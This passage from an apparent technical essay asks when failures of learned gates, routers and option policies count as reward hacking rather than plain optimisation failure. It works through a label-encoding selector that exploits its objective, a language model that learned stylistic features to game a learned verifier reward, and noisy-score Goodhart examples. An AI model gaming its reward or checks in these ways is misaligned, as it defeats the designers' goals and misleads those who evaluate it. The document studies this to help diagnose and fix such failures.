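The two cases differ in how the intended and actual results compare under the original objective. In the two-word example, the best code exploits a gap in the objective to reach a loss of 0.05, while an honest selector has a loss of at least 0.20.

Return does not depend on how long options last, provided that the long ones are as good as anything the agent could do by switching. If an option is still imperfect, ending it early can raise the return a little. But once the agent behaves optimally, one-step options have no advantage over long ones. Training ends up with short options because its updates only push toward shorter ones.

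The difference affects how hard the problem is to fix. If two solutions have equal loss, a tiny extra term can decide between them, as the penalty of 0.01 nearly did in the robot's maze. In the two-word example, a penalty on codes would have to exceed 0.15 for an honest selector to have the lower loss.

The label-encoding selector passes all four tests for reward hacking:

1. **A distinct signal that is a reasonable proxy.** Take a base selector that passes on each word with a probability of one half, and call an explanation good if someone who doesn't know the code could work out the label from it. With a predictor trained on these selections, low loss and good explanations have a correlation of 0.99.
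2. **A high score on the signal.** L2X reached 96% accuracy with one pixel.
3. **Harm from more optimisation.** The base selector gives a good explanation for a quarter of the reviews, and the code with the lowest loss never does. This also meets Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of reward hacking.
4. **A repair to the objective.** BASE-X and REAL-X used the same gradient estimator and penalty, but changing what the predictor trained on raised the evaluator's accuracy from 56.9% to 86.7%.

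The termination rule gives a less clear result. Tests 1 and 2 succeed because return is a reasonable proxy for what the designers want, and the robot with one-step options did well on it. Test 3 is doubtful because the highest return doesn't require short options, and whether the system did worse overall depends on how much the designers valued long ones. Test 4 succeeds because optimising return better wouldn't favour long options, whereas adding a deliberation cost restores them. The termination rule resembles reward hacking less than the selector does, because the system failed to provide something the designers had left out of the objective.

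Adding the penalty can introduce a new flaw in the objective, because it rewards options for lasting, while designers also want them to divide a task into useful parts. An agent can avoid the penalty entirely by using one option for the whole task. Johnson and Weitzenfeld describe this as a second way for options to degenerate, and at a penalty of 0.08 the average option lasted 45 steps on a path of about 50.

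## Whether optimisation failures inside a gate count as proxy optimisation or reward hacking

The selector that encodes the label is a clear case of reward hacking by a whole system. Most faulty gates are harder to classify. If a gate picks a worse component than it could have, different people might call that proxy optimisation, reward hacking or just a failure. The term they choose affects what designers try next.

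### Three positions

On the narrow view, a gate is reward hacking only if training scores it on a second objective and it does well on that objective at the expense of the shared one. Every other divergence is an optimisation failure. Skalse and colleagues define hacking as a relation between two reward functions, which fits this view. Laidlaw and colleagues wouldn't necessarily count mediocre but not obviously bad results as hacking, so they set a threshold at the base policy's return. The best argument for the narrow view is that it separates problems that need different fixes. The lookup-table compiler needed a different score, whereas a gate that never tries a good component only needs to try it.

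On the broad view, a gate optimises a proxy every time it runs. It has to choose before the loss is known, so it picks whatever has the highest learned score, which is an imperfect stand-in for the loss. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, come closest to this view, although they don't discuss gates. They argue that selecting or rewarding things by an imperfect proxy creates a pressure that pushes the proxy away from the goal, even if nobody intends it. In one of their examples, the brain uses dopamine signals to rank possible actions by value. Addictive drugs raise the signal directly, so the brain strengthens the connections that lead to drug use. They also argue that proxies are nearly unavoidable, because a system that consistently picks the better of two options has to rank them on a single scale and can rarely observe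 the goal itself. A router is in this position because it has to rank the experts before they run.

On the functional view, the main question is whether imperfect training systematically favours behaviour that a misaligned optimiser would also show. It matters little whether a second objective exists or whether anything inside the gate optimises. In online discussions of AI alignment, people argue for this view with the example of a company that picks its managers by a flawed test. Even if no candidate tries to game the test, the company will more often promote those who happen to work in ways that the test overrates. Training selects parameters in a similar way. A signal that would reward a misaligned optimiser also rewards a simple network that does the same things by accident, so keeping optimisers out of the model would not fix the problem.

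### Does a gate optimise a proxy whenever it runs?

The broad argument assumes that a gate picks the component with the highest score, and that this score is an imperfect proxy for the loss.

Most routers pick the options with the highest scores. Fang and colleagues' model can sample its control token instead, but this is a minor exception because sampling still picks the higher-scoring option more often.

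Whether the score stands in for the loss depends on the gate. The value estimates of a policy over options clearly stand in for the shared objective. A standard router doesn't estimate a loss, because only the differences between its scores matter. Adding 5 to all of them changes nothing, so a single score can't be a prediction of how well an expert will do.

The evidence that these differences track the loss is mixed. Yoon and colleagues describe routers as well aligned on confident tokens, but the results vary a lot between models. On those tokens, the router's set of experts was the best of 33 in 43% of cases for OLMoE, 14% for GPT-OSS-20B and 5% for DeepSeek-V2-Lite, compared with 3% by chance. After they retrained a single router, the share of confident tokens on which its set was the best fell from 43% to 27%, but the average probability of the actual token fell only from 99.5% to 99.4%.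 A router can therefore get much worse at ranking sets of experts without a noticeable change in the loss.

Hardly any learned score is exact, but a score must be related to the loss to be a proxy for it. On fragile tokens, some routers' scores may be nearly unrelated to the loss.

Whether a gate "optimises" depends on the definition. Byrnes (2020), in *Mesa-Optimizers vs "Steered Optimizers"*, reserves "optimizer" for an algorithm that at least sometimes uses foresight or planning to pursue a goal. A router that sorts 128 numbers and keeps the top eight uses no foresight, so it does not meet this definition. Proxy optimisation in a looser sense only requires choosing whatever scores highest on a proxy. In that sense, the broad argument succeeds for gates that estimate values but is doubtful for standard routers.

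The argument about proxy optimisation is harder to extend to the growing divergence that John and colleagues describe. They expect a pressure to diverge under two conditions. First, selection by the proxy must have consequences for the things it selects, and those things must have some way of producing more of the proxy. Second, some ways of raising the proxy must not serve the goal. For example, when officials in Hanoi paid a bounty for rat tails in 1902, some residents began to breed rats.

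An expert under a standard router can't do anything equivalent to breeding rats, because its score depends on the router's weights and the output of earlier layers. Changing the expert's own weights has no effect on its score for a given text. Training can make the expert more useful, and the router may then learn to score it higher, but the expert can't learn to get a higher score than its usefulness warrants. John and colleagues also stress that the pressure needn't lead to failure if something counteracts it. If a policy over options overestimates an option, further experience with that option tends to correct the estimate.

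### Picking the highest of several noisy scores

Choosing by an inexact score can lead to worse choices even if nothing exploits the score. Suppose a policy over options chooses between option A, with a true value of 0.6, and option B, with a true value of 0.5. Each time it chooses, its estimate of each option's value is equally likely to be 0.2 too high or 0.2 too low, and the two errors are independent.

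| Estimate of A | Estimate of B | Pick | Estimate of the pick | True value of the pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.7 | A | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | A | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 0.4 | 0.7 | B | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | A | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| | | Average | 0.675 | 0.575 |

The gate overestimates its pick by 0.1 on average, although its estimates of A and B are each right on average. This happens because the gate is more likely to pick an option when it overestimates that option.

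The effect shrinks as the estimates improve. With errors of 0.1 instead of 0.2, the average overestimate is 0.05. With errors of 0.04, the gate always picks A and the overestimate disappears.

A gate can also overestimate the option it picks without picking badly. If it chose among eight options that were all worth 0.5, with errors of 0.2 up or down, it would overestimate its pick by almost 0.2, but choosing any other option would be no better. Noise can do more harm when some estimates are less reliable than others. Suppose the gate's estimate of option A is exact, at 0.6, and three other options are worth 0.5, with each estimate equally likely to be 0.2 too high or 0.2 too low. The gate picks A only when all three of those estimates are too low, which happens one time in eight. The average true value of its picks is then 0.5125, slightly worse than the 0.525 from picking at random.

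This is the regressional variant of Goodhart's law, the mildest one. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, a forthcoming philosophy paper, Neth distinguishes two measures of the loss from using a proxy, one relative to the best possible outcome and the other relative to the status quo. The gate in the table does 0.025 worse than a perfect gate and 0.025 better than a coin toss. Conditional regret is a measure of the first kind, while the threshold of Laidlaw and colleagues concerns the second.

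Under their definition, this noise can still count as reward hacking if the base policy is good enough. For example, a base policy that ignores the estimates and picks A 90% of the time gets an average value of 0.59. Under that policy, the estimates have a correlation of about 0.15 with the true values, so they qualify as a proxy, and a gate that follows them gets only 0.575. But more accurate estimates of the same values would fix this without changing the objective, so the gate fails test 4. Calling it reward hacking would put an ordinary measurement error in the same category as the lookup-table compiler.

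### Choosing by a score and training on it

*Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (2026) used one learned score in both of these ways. Yeung and Ramaswamy trained a small language model on arithmetic puzzles and fitted a simple classifier to predict from the model's internal state whether its answer was right. The classifier was very accurate. When they had the model write 16 answers to each puzzle and kept the one the classifier scored highest, accuracy rose from 54.9% to 67.0%.

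They then used the same score as the reward for further training, and accuracy fell by 25 percentage points. The model had learned to produce stylistic features that used to accompany correct answers. When they multiplied the score by a check of whether the answer was correct, accuracy didn't collapse, because a wrong answer could no longer receive a high reward.

This is a student project on a model with half a billion parameters. Yeung and Ramaswamy repeated the selection experiment on a model three times as large, where accuracy rose by 8.6 points, but they didn't repeat the training experiment there. Still, the comparison shows how proxy optimisation differs from reward hacking. Picking the best of 16 answers optimises a proxy, but only among answers the model would have written anyway, whereas training on the score changes what the model writes to suit that score.

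A gate that chooses among fixed components resembles the selection experiment more than the other experiment. Joint training would resemble the other experiment if it rewarded components for having high scores, but the shared loss rewards them for good outputs. A gate can therefore optimise a proxy all the time without any reward hacking.

### Whether everything optimises something

One might object that if reward hacking requires a second objective, such an objective is always available. For any gate, we can define an objective that gives one point for each choice the gate makes and none for any other, so the gate gets a perfect score. If the gate has any regret, replacing the ideal gate with it raises this score and lowers performance on the shared objective, so every faulty gate seems to count as reward hacking.

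Neth discusses a related problem in decision theory. Anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms of consistency maximises some utility function, but we learn very little from this about whether their aims are good. Neth points out that an AI system could satisfy the axioms and still kill everyone. Maximisation is even less informative in Skalse and colleagues' framework when the reward is the same whatever happens, because every policy maximises it. Such a reward is also unhackable with any other reward.

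Laidlaw and colleagues' requirement excludes only some of these made-up objectives. In the toy example, where the base policy is a coin-tossing gate, it excludes "pick B" but allows "pick A", which correlates with low loss. A gate that always picks A would therefore count as having a reasonable proxy, even if training had never rewarded it for picking A.

A better safeguard is to accept a proposed objective only if we can derive it from the training method before looking at the gate's choices, and if it correctly predicts how the gate will change with more training. "Pick A" fails this test if training used only the shared loss. An exact gradient on that loss would move the gate towards B on type 2 inputs whenever B was better there, while "pick A" predicts the opposite.

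### A second objective that nobody wrote down

A biased update that happens to be the gradient of another function is a hard case for the narrow view. For example, the length-weighted update for choosing between long and short reasoning in effect follows the gradient of a sum of rewards that gives more weight to questions with short replies. Nobody wrote this sum down, and the training program never computes it.

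The altered sum can arguably count as an objective even if nobody chose it. Suppose one programmer deliberately writes an objective that gives more weight to questions with short replies, and follows its exact gradient. Another wants to maximise the true average reward but weights the tokens unevenly by mistake. On average, both programs make the same updates, so they should produce much the same gate. If only the first gate could count as reward hacking, the label would depend on what the programmers intended rather than on what the training does.

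The implicit objective is also non-trivial, because it follows from the update rule alone and predicts which way the gate will move from any starting point. When a conventional router and its experts learn together, biased updates can follow no single objective, and the gate's failure then doesn't count as reward hacking.

The narrow view therefore needs a small change: the second objective must shape the training, but it need not be written down. With this change, a gate that collapses to short answers while the average reward falls is a borderline case of reward hacking, because test 4 is inconclusive.

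### What imperfect search can favour

The functional view covers flaws in the search as well as flaws in the signal. In *Demons in Imperfect Search*, Wentworth (2020) describes a ball rolling downhill, guided only by the terrain right around it. Bumps that happen to steer the ball keep steering it, and the more effective ones come to dominate, until high walls keep the ball away from much lower ground. One of his real examples is a gene that biases inheritance in its own favour, which can spread even if it skews the population towards males until the species dies out.

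A reader asked Wentworth how this differs from an ordinary local optimum. He replied that the important part is a second selection process, in which patterns compete and the ones that best control the search survive. *Tessellating Hills* looks for the effect in gradient descent on a simple mathematical function. But that function has the self-strengthening built in, so it can't show how common such patterns are in practice.

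Experts that compete for tokens have something in common with Wentworth's bumps. An early lead brings an expert more tokens, so training selects partly for early speed, which isn't the same as being the best expert in the end. However, this feedback loop doesn't contain much of a second optimiser, because early speed doesn't work against the shared loss the way the gene works against the species, and the winning expert gets better at keeping rivals out only by getting better at the task.

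Repeating a training run with different random seeds can test whether training systematically favours a failure. The options Liu and Jing studied committed to bad moves in different cells, so they had no common direction. In Kumaresan's experiment, only one of three seeds sent Yoruba text to the Tamil specialist. Both failures look like accidents, whereas the length-weighted update should push the gate towards short answers in every run, and a strong balancing term pushes every run towards even use.

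A systematic failure isn't necessarily a hack, though. If a linear router can detect an input's length but not its type, it will probably sort by length with every seed, although no signal favours length over type. The functional view is right that designers should worry about such a pattern whether or not the gate has a goal. But it is too broad as a definition of reward hacking, because some misaligned optimiser would also make nearly any consistent mistake. The remedy on this view is to fix the signal, which doesn't help when the signal is correct and the search is at fault.

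### Verdicts on the six cases

The table applies the four tests to the five sources of divergence and to a flawed shared objective. The standard is the shared objective for the five sources, and what the designers want for the flawed objective. A dash means the test doesn't apply because there is no separate signal.

| | 1. Separate signal that is a reasonable proxy | 2. High score on it | 3. More optimisation does harm | 4. Repair lies in the objective | Verdict |
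|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary loss | Yes, if the reference gate neglects a useful component | At a high weight | At a high weight | Yes | Close to reward hacking at a high weight, not at the usual one |
| Biased gradient estimate | Only if the updates follow another function | Sometimes | Sometimes | Usually not | Mostly plain failure, but length weighting is borderline |
| Local optimum | No | – | – | No | Plain failure |
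| Exploration deficit | No | – | – | No | Plain failure, with proxy optimisation if the gate follows value estimates |
| Distribution shift | Only if the training loss counts as a proxy for the loss in use | Yes | Unclear | Partly, through new training data | Usually error, sometimes goal misgeneralization |
| Flawed shared objective | Yes | Yes | Yes for the selector, doubtful for options that end at once | Yes | Reward hacking by the whole system for the selector, a weaker resemblance for the options |

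### What depends on the label

Designers who believe a gate is reward hacking will try to change what training rewards. If they believe it is only failing to optimise its objective, they will keep the objective and try to improve the gradient estimates, the exploration or the starting point. The router update that Yoon and colleagues tested kept next-token prediction as the objective.

The label also affects whether more training is likely to help. More data usually helps when value estimates are noisy, but more of the same training may change nothing if the problem is a local optimum or a severe lack of exploration. If the problem is reward hacking, more training can do harm, and the harm may not appear until late. In one of Yeung and Ramaswamy's runs, the collapse came only at about step 40. Skalse and colleagues add that better optimisation can change behaviour abruptly. They cite a simulated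 running task in which a stronger method found a cartwheeling gait that scored so highly it broke the simulator.

Neth suggests a cautious rule, which is to stop optimising a proxy once things get worse and then look for a better one. This requires only a rough sense of whether the true objective is rising or falling. For a gate, designers can get that by tracking the shared loss separately from any added terms. The rule limits the damage from a hacked proxy, but it doesn't help with a stuck gate, because the gate's loss may never rise.

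Mistaking an optimisation failure for reward hacking, or the reverse, can make matters worse. In the toy example with a strong balancing term, a designer who blamed the gate's high task loss on poor optimisation might switch to a stronger optimiser, which would raise that loss further. In the case where A became a generalist and B was left untrained, a designer who diagnosed reward hacking might rewrite a correct loss. A balancing term strong enough to make that gate use B again would also give it a second objective.
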